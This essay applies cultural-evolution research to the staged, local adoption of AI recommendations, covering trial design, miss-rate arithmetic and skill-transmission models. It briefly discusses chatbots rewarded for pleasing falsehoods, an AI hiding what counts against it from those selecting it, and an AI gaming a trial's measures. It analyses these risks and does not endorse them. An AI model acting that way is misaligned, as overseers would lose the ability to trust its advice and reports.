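# Adopting AI Recommendations in Stages, Locally and from Several Sources

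## How selection tested traditions, and what AI advice lacks

An AI recommendation is advice from an AI system, which people adopt on trust because they cannot check the reasoning behind it. People also cook, farm and bring up children largely in ways they learned from others, and few could say what every step is for. But earlier generations tried those practices first. Some of the people who tried bad ones suffered for it, and neighbours copied whoever was doing well. An AI recommendation can reach every household and ministry at once without having been tested in this way.

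Several proposals would restore part of that test by changing how people adopt AI advice. A few towns or provinces could go first, or adoption could proceed in steps, each starting only after the results of the previous one are known. Users could consult several different models. Some communities could keep an existing practice going without AI. These measures all have a drawback, because places still waiting for sound advice don't benefit from it. To judge the proposals, we need some idea of what the old test did and how well it worked, which are questions for the study of cultural evolution.

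### Variation, copying and selection

In this field, culture means information that people acquire from one another by teaching or imitation and that affects how they behave. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes its evolution through three properties. Variation means that different practices exist side by side. Copying, which the paper calls transmission, carries practices from person to person. Selection makes some practices more common than others because people adopt them at different rates.

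That definition of selection is broad enough to cover the spread of a catchy tune. In the narrower kind that tests practices, people drop those that serve them badly, or die of them, and copy better ones. It can also work on whole groups through cultural group selection, in which a practice spreads because the groups that hold it do better than others or because other groups imitate them. A culture can also change without selection to constrain it, which is called drift, and the economist Robin Hanson fears that much modern change is drift.

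In *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2023) describes how, through selective copying, each generation takes over a body of know-how, recombines and filters it, and passes on a larger and better adapted one. Learners choose whom to copy by looking for skill, success and age. They also watch whom other people watch, which is how prestige comes to guide copying. They rarely know which of a successful person's habits made the difference. The blog Slate Star Codex, in a *Book Review* of Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*, quotes his example of a basketball star who practises hard in the off-season, prays before games and likes carrots. A learner who cannot tell which of these matters may copy all three.

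Not everyone accepts that selection explains much about culture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) describes Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin's objection that culture has no true counterpart to biological reproduction or natural selection, and that the analogy leaves out power and particular history. A milder objection is that what people choose to copy depends on the culture they already have, so "selection" may add little to an ordinary historical account. The argument about AI advice depends only on the modest claim that practices with bad and visible results tend to lose ground. Still, these doubts are a good reason not to assume a custom is useful just because it has lasted.

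### The Fijian taboo on shark

Pregnant women on Yasawa Island in Fiji avoid certain sea foods, including shark. Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, studied these taboos in three villages that get most of their protein from reef fish. Eating fish there carries a risk of ciguatera, a poisoning caused by toxins from a microscopic organism that lives on seaweed. The toxins build up along the food chain, reaching dangerous levels in large predatory fish, and can harm a foetus and pass into breast milk. In a random sample of 60 adults, 58 per cent reported at least one episode of fish poisoning.

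The researchers showed mothers a checklist of 17 foods that included five kinds of sea animal chosen as toxic: moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle. More than 87 per cent of the women named each of the five as taboo in pregnancy, and far fewer named any other food. The researchers then interviewed 75 women about 269 pregnancies to estimate rates of fish poisoning. In ordinary adult life, a woman had a 7 per cent chance of being poisoned in a year. The rate was 4.3 per cent during pregnancy and 2.7 per cent during breastfeeding. The pregnancy figure slightly understates the risk because nausea puts many women off all fish in the first three months; over the last 28 weeks, the rate was 4.8 per cent.

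Most women had learned the taboos from mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law. Nearly a quarter mentioned "wise women", whom the villagers respect for their knowledge of medicine and birth. Fewer than 5 per cent mentioned their own experience. A woman can therefore follow the taboos, and benefit from them, without knowing what the toxin does to a foetus.

"Nobody knows why" goes a bit too far. Fijians elsewhere know a good deal about poisonous fish. *Local and Traditional Ecological Knowledge of Fish Poisoning in Fiji* lists species together with the reefs and seasons in which local people consider them toxic. *Food taboos* offers a rival account of where such rules come from, suggesting that people noticed who fell ill after eating what, and banned the food. That is easy to believe of a shrimp allergy, because the symptoms appear quickly. Harm to an unborn child from a shark its mother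 ate months earlier would be much harder to spot.

Henrich and Henrich concede that their data do not prove that the taboos lower the rate, because pregnant women may differ in other ways. They wanted to compare women who kept the taboos with women who did not, but almost everyone kept them. Any AI recommendation that everyone follows will create the same difficulty, because there will be nobody to compare its followers with.

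### The wheel experiment

Field researchers usually study a tradition long after selection has shaped it. In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment, run in Lille, that let them watch selection happen. They built a wheel with four spokes and a movable weight on each. Each weight had 12 possible positions, giving 12⁴ = 20,736 arrangements. The task was to make the wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Its speed depends on how close the weights sit to the axle (the moment of inertia) and where the centre of mass lies at the start.

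The participants, French students, worked in 14 chains of five. Each had five tries, then passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next person. Each participant then took a test of understanding, predicting which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. On the final try, wheel speed averaged 123.6 metres an hour for the first people in the chains and 145.7 for the fifth, against a possible maximum of about 154. Test scores barely changed, going from 4.60 out of ten to 4.47.

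In another 14 chains, people could also pass on a written theory, and their wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both factors. Those who inherited a theory about one factor ended up understanding that factor better and the other worse, apparently because they tried fewer kinds of wheel. An explanation given with AI advice might narrow people's search in a similar way, though the experiment didn't test this.

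François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon suspected that the test of understanding was flawed. It offered three answers, "wheel 1", "wheel 2" and "no difference", and "no difference" was always wrong. Anyone who assumed that the three answers were equally common would have lost about a third of the marks. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* describes how they rebuilt the apparatus and wrote two new 24-item tests without that option. They found that understanding rose along with speed. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 people. They reproduced the gains in speed, but concluded that the set-up records what people do and cannot show what they are thinking.

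So there is real doubt about whether understanding stayed flat, but all three teams found that the wheels got faster, so that result is not in doubt. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, still count improvement without accurate causal understanding among the field's main findings, and add that it requires people to copy successful solutions selectively. The Lille team claimed only that improvement need not depend on how much each person understands, not that reasoning plays no part.

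For AI advice, the track matters more than the test, because without the track participants could not have told which arrangements to keep. Every wheel had to run on it, participants saw the wheel's speed within seconds, and a bad arrangement used up one of their five tries.

### The four selection benefits

A selection benefit is any protection that a tested practice has and an untested one lacks. Henrich retells the story of an expedition that shows all four benefits. In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain led a party of 27 men into the Darien forest of Panama, against the advice of the Cuna who lived there. The men's fishhook broke and they could not make another. They fell ill from eating toxic plants and animals, and six of them died. A British survey team with Cuna canoes and guides rescued the rest.

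1. Errors filtered out. The Cuna had long since learned which plants and animals were safe to eat. Strain's men found out by eating them.
2. Fit to local conditions. Strain's men signalled to one another with gunshots, which did not carry through the forest. The Cuna used drums, whose low notes do.
3. Failures kept small. Strain's decision killed six people and harmed nobody who had not gone with him.
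4. A fallback left in place. The Cuna were still there, with canoes that worked.

Local conditions include a community's other practices. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, gives the example of Sweden before 1967, where people drove on the left in cars with the steering wheel on the left, so they could not see well when overtaking. In another example, traditional maize recipes in the Americas add wood ash or another alkali, which releases the vitamin niacin and prevents the disease pellagra. Henrich reports that when interviewers asked about the ash, people said it was just their "custom". Europeans adopted maize without this custom, which led to three million cases of vitamin deficiency and up to a hundred thousand deaths in the United States, according to the Slate Star Codex review.

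If everyone adopts a recommendation at once, it cannot fail on a small scale first, and there is no fallback if it fails. This is true however good the adviser is. It is less clear whether AI advice falls short in filtering out errors and fitting local conditions. An AI system may catch its own mistakes by reasoning, and it can give different advice to a fishing village and a city. But neither the corrections nor the local advice has been checked against results, a process that took generations in Fiji and seconds in Lille.

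### Where the adviser does better

Selection tested many traditions poorly. Between 13 and 37 per cent of the Fijian women also avoided foods such as octopus, pork and freshwater eel in pregnancy. Freshwater eel is not toxic, but Henrich and Henrich think that women who had received unclear teaching about it inferred that it was unsafe because it resembles the moray. Since the mistake only means missing a meal now and then, nobody notices and corrects it.

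Some women in South Africa's Eastern Cape blame children's ringworm and weak immunity on fish, potatoes or peaches that the mother ate in pregnancy, according to *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences*, though no evidence supports the link. Other taboos may do harm. *Dietary diversity and fish consumption of mothers and their children* describes fishing households in Komodo District, Indonesia, where mothers keep fish from infants for fear of allergies and upset stomachs. In the wet season, 32 per cent of mothers ate fish when their child did not. Fish is among the most nourishing foods those households have, and a slow loss of nutrition is the kind of harm people will miss when they copy successful neighbours.

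An adviser that knows some toxicology and nutrition could tell the Fijian mother that the eel is safe and the Indonesian mother that the fish is probably good for her child. It could also help with a new drug or a new crop disease, for which tradition offers no guidance because selection works only on cases that have come up many times. Science helped in the maize case too. Scientists identified the missing vitamin in 1937, and an industrial version of the alkali treatment then made maize safe for people who had never inherited the recipe.

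### Copying people and copying machines

The essayist Rudolf Laine doubts that people can rely on their habit of copying successful neighbours when they take advice from AI, even if that advice is often good. Laine distinguishes searching for an answer from scratch from drawing on a store of answers built up by earlier searches, and counts culture as such a store. Humans add to it by copying the successful, and Laine gives three reasons why AI fits badly into that habit.

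The instinct to copy prestigious people probably responds only to other humans, or to machines that imitate them closely enough to exploit it. Copying also works well only when the one being copied has roughly the same goals as the copier and comes from a setting that rewarded those goals. Someone who copied an alien's farming methods would grow vegetables that no human could eat. Copying someone who has abilities one lacks is also unwise, as when a beginner tries an expert's skateboard trick. Laine adds that AI may also make copying other humans less useful. If success comes to depend mostly on handling AI systems, successful people's other habits will carry less information about how to live.

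The skateboard point is the weakest of these for advice, because an adviser can allow for the listener's abilities. The point about shared wants and settings is stronger. Henrich's work suggests adding that learners look for signs that the person they copy believes what he or she says, such as eating a mushroom before recommending it. An AI system does not act on its own advice in this way or live among the people who follow it. However, Derex and colleagues report that people in experiments copy prestige only where it tracks success, and prefer prestige earned in the same field. If users are as careful with AI systems, a system's fame in mathematics should have little effect on whether they trust its advice about child-rearing.

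Laine's counterpoint is that AI systems could be very good at cultural evolution among themselves. A human who finds a better method has to succeed with it, and others have to notice and then perhaps practise it for months. Developers can copy an AI system the moment it has learned something, so copies of the best system at a task can quickly make up most of the systems doing it. The systems might then accumulate useful practices that no single one devised. But this process would favour whatever traits get a system copied, and Laine warns that persuasiveness could be one. The process would test practices for human communities only if the results of those practices decided which systems spread.

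### Machine culture

Brinkmann and colleagues trace the influence of AI through all three parts of cultural evolution. Their main example of new variation is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with moves hardly any human would have played. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games and reached superhuman strength after playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Professional players, whose decisions had barely improved since 1950, got markedly better afterwards, and some of their new moves resembled neither the old human style nor the program's. The case is encouraging but easy, because Go has rules and a score, which let the program test each idea in play before any human copied it. Advice on diet or pensions can't be tested this way. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, language models mostly reproduce what humans have written, so some of their advice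 is old, tested practice in new words.

Chatbots can make copying more faithful by preserving and teaching knowledge that people would otherwise forget, though they work poorly for languages and communities with little training data. Brinkmann and colleagues also expect people to pass on fewer compact theories where raw data and a model predict well enough. That would leave users with less to check a recommendation against.

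AI systems also undergo selection, but often for qualities other than the long-term effects of their advice. Recommender systems, which choose what users see, tend to favour whatever holds attention. Human raters shape chatbots by marking the answers they prefer, which can reward pleasing falsehoods, and buyers choose models by price and convenience. A model can do well by all these measures even if its advice causes harm that takes twenty years to appear.

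Variation is also at risk, because market forces may leave the world with a few monolithic models. Brinkmann and colleagues also mention the opposite danger, that models could become so personal that people no longer share a picture of the world. For safety, they suggest using selection among companies, cities and nation states, which already compete with and copy one another. They argue that this selection could continue once those bodies rely on AI, and that people could design the process deliberately.

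## What a trial process needs to filter out bad advice

Competition among cities and countries can protect people from bad AI advice only if it tends to weed that advice out. The case for expecting this has four steps:

1. Traditions earn trust because people tried different practices and kept the ones that served them well.
2. An AI recommendation that everyone adopts at once has neither the variety nor the sorting behind it.
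3. People can supply both through the way they adopt the recommendation.
4. The harm they avoid by doing so outweighs the good that sound advice would have done in the meantime.

Similarly, in *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), the psychologist Donald Campbell wanted modern nations to try out new government programmes, learn whether they worked, and then keep, imitate, modify or discard them. Campbell and Stanley had defended experiments in education partly as a way to avoid replacing old wisdom with worse novelties. Picciotto's *Donald T. Campbell's Evolutionary Perspective and its Implications for Evaluation* connects Campbell's work on evaluating programmes with his theory that knowledge grows through blind variation and selection.

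Whether the fourth step holds depends on how the harm avoided compares with what is lost through delay, and that varies between recommendations. The other three steps depend on how selection works, and each needs some correction.

### Where a tradition's record comes from

In *Our Big Oops*, Robin Hanson compares cultural evolution to driving. A car stays on the road only if its speed, the bends and the driver's delay in steering stay within limits. Similarly, a culture needs enough variety and selection pressure to stay healthy, given how fast its surroundings change and how fast it drifts.

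Hanson thinks these four quantities were favourable three hundred years ago. The population took about a thousand years to double, so the surroundings changed slowly. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures lived largely apart and were reluctant to change. War, famine and disease destroyed the ones that went wrong, and neighbouring cultures replaced them. Now the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and activists push for changes that have little to do with survival. A few hundred national cultures, with a single elite culture above them, have replaced the peasant cultures, and cultures now rarely die.

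Hanson worries about norms that nobody can change alone, and exempts technology and business, where people can vary what they do on their own and innovation is faster than ever. AI advice will cover both kinds of practice. A household can change its diet without asking anyone, but it can't change how elections are run on its own.

The post offers no measurements of drift and covers history only in broad terms. Still, it supports the first step of the argument and shows how grim the old test was. Hanson mentions bringing back poverty, war and disease as a possible remedy but admits the costs would be severe, so anyone who wants the old sorting needs a way to get it without the deaths. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* goes through some milder remedies and finds most of them blocked. New small communities lose their children to the mainstream unless they are very insular, most people hate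 cults, and national law now settles many of the questions that localities used to decide differently.

People also disagree about what it means for a practice to have worked. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view drift is a problem, since selection is still working if liberal societies shrink and the Amish replace them. Hanson replied that people value things about their culture that would be lost with it, as Romans did. That is a fair answer, but it means survival is no longer the only measure. A custom can help a group outlast its neighbours and still make its members miserable, so those who run a trial of AI advice have to decide for themselves what counts as a good result.

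### What universal adoption leaves out

Universal advice still leaves some variety, since a model can tailor its advice and many users will ignore it. But *Technohybridism* (2026), which is about how AI-written wording spreads through a society, gives a reason to expect less variety than there seems to be. People who draw on the same few models choose from the same set of candidates, which excludes anything the models never propose. The argument is theoretical, but it should apply to recommendations as well as to phrases.

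Some sorting of advice still happens, because people choose among AI systems, as *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out, and a country can drop bad advice it has adopted. But it is hard to know that the advice was to blame. As with the Fijian taboos, almost nobody is left who didn't follow it, so its followers can mostly be compared only with people in the past, whose lives also differed in other ways.

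Richerson, Boyd and Efferson, in *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, call China's one-child policy unnecessary because the country's shift to smaller families was already well advanced when the policy began. An official who watched only the national birth rate would have seen it fall and credited the policy.

Bad advice is harder to filter out when it spreads quickly. Hanson holds that technology has gone through enough selection among many trials to support its fast gains. A reader of *fear change* counters that a new technology now spreads almost at once, so it avoids the slow "pressure test" that a gene has to pass. AI advice could avoid that test even more easily, since nobody has to build or ship anything.

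### The foragers and the new herd

A story in Hanson's *Beware Boldly Going Together* suggests that adopting advice gradually isn't enough to prevent harm, although Hanson tells it to make a different point. A group of foragers has always followed one kind of herd. Someone spots a new kind of animal that is tastier, easier to catch and more numerous. Some of the group switch to it, and over the next few years nearly everyone else does too. Then the new herd changes its route and leads them into land their elders hardly know. Food is still plentiful, so they go on. The herd comes to a steep mountain range a mile high and climbs it in a day, on feet like a goat's. The people would need weeks to climb it, by which time the herd would be gone, and most of them starve.

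Hanson means this as a warning about modern culture, which left its old ways for economic growth and may have gone too far to return. But the foragers were fairly careful. They investigated the new herd, a few of them went first, and the rest followed because those few were eating well. They adopted the change gradually, guided by results, and still died. The flaw in the plan became clear only at the mountains, when they could no longer go back.

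One reader answered with a story about a group that obeys its elders, ignores the tastier herd and follows the old one until none are left. The reader added that surroundings change whether or not people do, and there may be nothing safe to return to. Another reader thought successful groups test the new path while keeping the old one.

The first reader's point means that a trial has to test the old practice too, because refusing all AI advice can also turn out badly. Some people need to follow each herd, and each party needs to hear how well the other is eating. In Hanson's version, a few people stayed with the old herd. They were the group's only fallback, and Hanson doesn't say what became of them.

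### Five conditions

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich set out the biologist Richard Lewontin's minimal recipe for natural selection, which also consists of variation, selection and copying. In biology, copying means that offspring resemble their parents, and nobody has to watch or choose. Richerson and colleagues suggest that Polynesian boats improved partly in this way, because crews with better boats more often lived to pass on the design. They contrast this with a gentler process in which someone tries two practices and keeps the better one. They see much of policy as making such choices to escape the harsher kind of selection.

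Trials of AI advice are meant to be the gentler kind. They need everything in Lewontin's recipe, plus some things that a blind process doesn't need.

Places have to make differing choices, with some declining the advice or taking it up later than others.

Each place in the trial has to bear most of the effects of its own choice. If a town follows advice to empty its waste into the river, it will look healthy, and the next town downstream will look badly run.

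The results have to be visible in time, which means before most other places have committed themselves. The foragers failed here.

A trial process can filter out bad advice only if places harmed by the advice drop it and other places adopt advice because it worked well elsewhere. Later adopters also have to receive the same advice that was tested. If a developer updates the model between the trial and wider adoption, the trial results may no longer apply to the advice people receive. Natural selection has a similar requirement, which Lewontin described as offspring resembling their parents. Biological inheritance meets it, but nothing guarantees that an updated model will give the same advice.

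Finally, people must be able to abandon a recommendation that turns out badly. The old practice or another workable one must still exist, along with people who know how to carry it out, and the harm done in the meantime must be bearable. Selection in Lewontin's sense can work without this condition, because bad boat designs disappear when their crews drown.

Several processes look like selection but lack one of these conditions. Under drift, towns may take up and abandon AI advice as fashions change. Their choices differ, but because no town copies what worked elsewhere, they end up no better off on average. Monitoring provides results but nothing to compare them with, as with the Chinese birth rate. A ministry can track thirty indicators and still not know what would have happened without the advice.

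A controlled experiment compares people who get the advice with people who don't, and it does this best when the advice is assigned at random. But it only produces an estimate, and if ministers shelve the report, the bad practice keeps spreading. Selection changes what people do, whether or not anyone learns why. Campbell's proposal combined experiments with selection by using their results to decide which programmes to keep.

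### How many sites it takes

Suppose n trial sites follow a recommendation with a hidden fault, and each has a probability q of revealing it during the trial. If the sites are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 0.1, ten sites miss the fault 35 per cent of the time and thirty sites miss it 4 per cent. For a rarer fault, with q at 0.01, thirty sites miss it 74 per cent of the time, and it takes about 300 to bring that down to 5 per cent.

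The value of q depends on how often the harm occurs and on whether somebody notices it, connects it with the advice and reports it. Better reporting can therefore substitute for extra sites. With ten sites, raising q from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the miss rate from 35 to 11 per cent. If q stayed at 0.1, achieving the same reduction would take 21 sites.

The length of the trial matters more than either. If the harm appears only after the trial has ended, q is zero and the trial is certain to miss it, however many sites it includes. For example, a two-year trial in ten thousand villages will miss a harm that takes twenty years to appear.

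Independence is also easy to lose. Suppose advice about which grain to plant goes wrong only in a drought. Half of all trial periods include a drought, which hits every site at once, and the fault then shows up at each site with probability 0.2. The average q is still 0.1, but a trial at thirty sites now misses the fault about half the time, because the fault can't show up anywhere in a wet period.

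More sites also bring more false alarms. If bad luck makes sound advice look harmful in 5 per cent of sites, there is a 79 per cent chance that at least one of thirty will raise an alarm. Requiring two alarms lowers that to 45 per cent, but raises the chance of missing a real fault from 4 to 18 per cent at q = 0.1. Whoever sets the rule has to decide which mistake is worse, and the false alarm may well be worse when a recommendation could save many lives.

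All these calculations assume that every site follows the same advice. When each place makes its own choice, the risk of widespread failure depends on how likely they are to fail together. The Schumacher Center for a New Economics publishes an example about fisheries along a coast, where any change of rules has a one-in-ten chance of failing. A single agency would fail along the whole coast one time in ten, while three independent authorities would all fail one time in a thousand. (The published text gives one in a hundred, which is the figure for two.) If all three took their rules from the same AI model, they could easily make the same mistake, and the chance of all three failing would move back towards one in ten.

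Complete separation also has drawbacks, because authorities that never communicate can't copy one another's successes, even though they will fail separately. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, treats every policy as an experiment that may fail, but also examines the limits of completely independent systems. Ostrom favours polycentric government, which has many overlapping centres of authority.

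### What the choosers select for

Trials give people results to act on, but people may copy each other for reasons unrelated to the results, or may measure the wrong thing. Boudry and Friederich respond to the prediction that natural selection will make AI systems selfish by arguing that it depends on who is selecting. Breeders have produced meek, obedient dogs by keeping aggressive ones from breeding, and fighting dogs by doing the opposite. Boudry and Friederich also quote Darwin's remark that humans can select only "external and visible characters", whereas nature acts on every internal organ.

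People who run trials of AI advice, like breeders, miss what they aren't looking for. If ministers copy the curriculum with the best test scores, they will get curricula that are good at raising test scores. Blind selection could in principle remove practices with harms that nobody had thought to measure, as it seems to have done with the Fijian sea foods. However, deliberate choice is quicker and kinder, because blind selection can take many generations and doesn't remove misery that has no effect on survival or copying.

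Boudry and Friederich also accept that an AI system might hide anything that counted against it if it understood how people were selecting it, although they doubt that selection would gradually produce such a system. An adviser with that understanding could also favour recommendations that do well on the measures used in a trial.

People could adopt advice because it is persuasive, regardless of its results. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In one experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a chat. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped to choose the proposals and had spent about eight hours on paid research. The AI systems moved opinion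 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various groups of human persuaders. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers.

Much of the advantage seems to come from volume. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' typing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The study didn't measure whether people ended up with truer opinions. Persuading people with facts is often good, but the systems argued for proposals chosen in advance, so their success doesn't show that they had judged those proposals to be right. If an AI system tells a mayor why its plan is working in a neighboring town, the mayor may be persuaded by the plan's merits or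 by the system's skill in argument, so it would be safer to get the results from someone else.

Even people who copy only what has worked can go wrong if they judge it by individual results. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each picked one of three language models and told it to act either selfishly or for the group. The models wrote strategies for games in which each player gains by contributing less to a common effort or taking more from a shared resource, but everyone does badly if all players do this. Users then tended to copy those who had earned more.

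The researchers scored outcomes from 0 per cent, the worst total the game allowed, to 100 per cent, the best. With 64 players in a game, selfish instructions took over and the population ended up scoring between 4 and 23 per cent. With four players, it ended up scoring between 57 and 91 per cent. In a large group, a selfish player does better than the cooperators around it while lowering everyone's score. Small groups sometimes consist entirely of cooperators, and in two of the three games those groups probably did well enough for others to copy them.

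These results come from simulated users playing simple games, and the figures changed with how strongly users favoured high earners. But the mechanism is familiar from ordinary life, and it suggests comparing whole communities instead of copying the most successful person in each. A similar conflict can arise over time. In the model in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026), individual copying favours AI use that brings quick benefits but slows later progress.

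### When conditions change

Advice can also pass a well-run trial and later go out of date. Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths (2022), in *The experimental evolution of human culture*, placed 4,800 people in 180 computer simulations, each with 40 generations of 40 participants. Participants judged whether a display held more blue or yellow dots. Some saw the dots for a second, while others saw only what earlier participants had chosen. The right answer switched every ten generations.

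After a long stable period, people who saw the choices of the whole previous generation were right 90 per cent of the time, but immediately after a switch they were right 11 per cent of the time. People who saw only one earlier choice were right 70 per cent of the time in stable periods and 29 per cent after a switch. Most participants leaned heavily towards the majority, so seeing more of the earlier choices made them more likely to be wrong after a switch. In some simulations they could pay a small fee to look at the dots as well, but hardly anyone did so in the first generation after a switch, when it would have helped most.

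The experiment has an important limit as a guide to trials because participants couldn't tell which of their predecessors had been right. Selection acted on a simulated gene that determined who saw the dots, but participants could copy only what was popular, not what had succeeded. The collapse is evidence about copying without visible results, and a trial that kept publishing results should recover faster.

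A recommendation that has passed its trial still needs testing, because the result applies only to the conditions at the time. It also helps if some people don't adopt it. About 5 per cent of participants went against the majority more often than not, and Morgan and colleagues think this minority preserved useful variation.

### Five hard cases

The conditions distinguish recommendations more clearly than their importance or the adviser's confidence would. The table lists five matters on which a government or a household might follow AI advice.

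| Advice on | Can places choose differently? | Do effects stay local? | When would harm show? | Is there a way back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet | Yes, even household by household | Mostly | Within hours for an allergy, after decades for heart disease | Usually, but not for a foetus already harmed |
| A school curriculum | Yes, school by school | Mostly | Within a year for test scores, after decades for adult life | For the school, but not for pupils who have left |
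| A new constitution | Only whole countries, or states in a federation | Partly | Perhaps not until the first serious crisis | Difficult if the winners can block repeal |
| Monetary policy | Only currency by currency | Partly, since trade and exchange rates carry effects abroad | After a year or two, or much later for a financial crisis | For the interest rate, but not for lost jobs and savings |
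| Releasing particles to cool the climate | No | No | Within months for some effects, after many years for others | Partly, but stopping suddenly would let warming return fast |

Diet advice is the easiest to try locally and undo, but a short trial reveals only the harms that appear quickly. Doctors can watch early signs such as blood pressure, which raises q above zero for the diseases those signs predict, but doesn't help detect a harm that nobody suspects.

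Schools can try a new curriculum in a few places and return to the old one if they keep its books and some teachers who know how to use them. But pupils can't get back the time they spend on a bad curriculum, so a careful authority would start with one subject or one year.

A constitution is much harder to test. A city or province can try out parts of it, such as a voting system, but the powers of a president or a supreme court can't be tried on a small scale. Richerson and colleagues describe institutional change as a contest in which votes count in proportion to power. On that view, a constitution that gives power to the wrong people also gives them the means to keep it. People's skills and investments are also suited to the existing rules, which makes any change difficult, including a change back.

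A country with a single currency can't test monetary policy locally, because a town can't set its own interest rate. But the world's many central banks have made different choices and can study one another's mistakes. That variety would shrink if they all took advice from the same model.

Particles released high in the atmosphere spread around the planet. A small release can test the equipment and some of the chemistry, but its effect on the climate would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in the weather. A release large enough to measure would affect everyone. Volcanic eruptions do something similar for a year or two, which gives scientists some evidence, but neither eruptions nor any set of trial sites can show the effects of decades of continuous use. Richerson and colleagues observe that, for problems on this scale, selection among groups would require competition between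 planets, with terrible consequences for the losers. They conclude that people have to rely on deciding together before they know the results.

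## Trying recommendations in separate communities first

A few towns can follow AI advice on schooling or diet while their neighbours carry on as before. This tests the advice only if the towns stay different until the results come in. Suppose one town adopts a practice that brings benefits slowly, and the next town adopts one that brings benefits at once but does harm later. If people in the first town keep comparing themselves with the second, many will switch within a year, and nobody will find out which practice was better. A boundary that slows this copying allows time for the long-run effect of the slower practice to appear.

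Boundaries also have costs, because small communities that are cut off from others can lose skills they already had.

Zhong and colleagues built a model in which a boundary of this kind determines which of two ways of using AI prevails. People can use AI as a complement, asking for suggestions and doing the work themselves, or as a substitute, letting it do most of the work. For an essay, someone using AI as a complement asks for ideas and an outline, while someone using it as a substitute asks for the essay itself.

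### How copying the best person raises skill

The model starts from Henrich's (2004) *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. Each of N people tries to copy the most skilled person among them. Most end up worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of those. A generation here is a round of learning, so it could be an age group or the same toolmakers one season later.

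Henrich models the result of each attempt with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. Zhong and colleagues also use it because it is roughly what you get when learners make several attempts and keep the best one. Its shape depends on α, which is how far the most common result falls short of the person copied, and β, which is how widely the results spread. If a skill is hard to copy and everyone makes the same mistakes, α is large and β is small.

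The growth rate follows in a few steps. If the best person has skill z, the probability that a single learner ends up at or below some level x is

exp(−e^(−(x − z + α)/β)).

The probability that all N learners end up at or below x is this expression raised to the power N. That multiplies the inner exponential by N, which has the same effect as sliding the whole curve up by β ln N. The best of the N learners therefore also follows a Gumbel distribution, with its peak at z − α + β ln N. The mean of a Gumbel distribution lies 0.577β above its peak, so the expected change in the best skill per generation is

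−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

The average skill grows at the same rate, because each generation's average stays a fixed distance from the person that generation copied. The −α term is the skill people lose by copying imperfectly, and the other term is what they gain from having many different attempts to choose from, which grows with the number of learners. Skill improves only if N is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577), which is about 616 people when α = 7 and β = 1.

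Henrich wanted to explain what happened in Tasmania after rising seas cut it off from Australia, between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At a site called Rocky Cape, people left one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago. By 4,000 years ago they left one for every fifteen, and later none. Henrich estimates that only about 800 people were available to learn any given craft. Stone tools, which are easier to copy, improved a little over the same period, as the formula allows.

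Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up tools and practices because they no longer needed them, and one of them doubts that the Tasmanians ever fished. Henrich replies that foragers in Tierra del Fuego, where the climate is at least as harsh, used nets, barbed spears and sewn capes. These foragers had also kept in touch with larger groups to the north. The comparison supports his argument but covers only a handful of societies, and other researchers have pointed to places where tool complexity doesn't match population size.

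### A worked example

In the model, AI reduces both α and β, so its users make smaller errors on average but get more similar results. In the main comparison, the complement cuts α by 20 per cent and β by 5 per cent, and the substitute cuts both by half. The table applies the formula to 1,000 people who all use AI in the same way, for a skill that is hard to copy (α = 7) and one that is easy to copy (α = 1), with β = 1 in both cases. "Average result" is how the average learner compares with the person copied.

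| | Average result, α = 7 | Growth per generation, α = 7 | Average result, α = 1 | Growth per generation, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | −6.42 | 0.48 | −0.42 | 6.48 |
| Complement | −5.05 | 1.51 | −0.25 | 6.31 |
| Substitute | −3.21 | 0.24 | −0.21 | 3.24 |

For the hard skill, people who look only at their own results will choose the substitute, the worst of the three for the group. The complement is best for the group, growing six times as fast.

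For the easy skill, the substitute still gives the best average result by a very small margin, but the group now does best without AI. Learners are already close to the person they copy, so AI has little error to remove, and any loss of variety outweighs the benefit of removing that error.

The ranking changes again for very hard skills. With 1,000 people and these cuts, no AI is best for the group when α/β is below about 1.9, the complement is best between about 1.9 and 11.2, and the substitute is best above that. But above 11.2 skill declines under all three options, and the substitute only slows the decline. So the model doesn't support a general rule against letting AI do the work. The best choice depends on the kind of skill, which is a reason to find out which kind it is, but a school board can't simply look up α and β.

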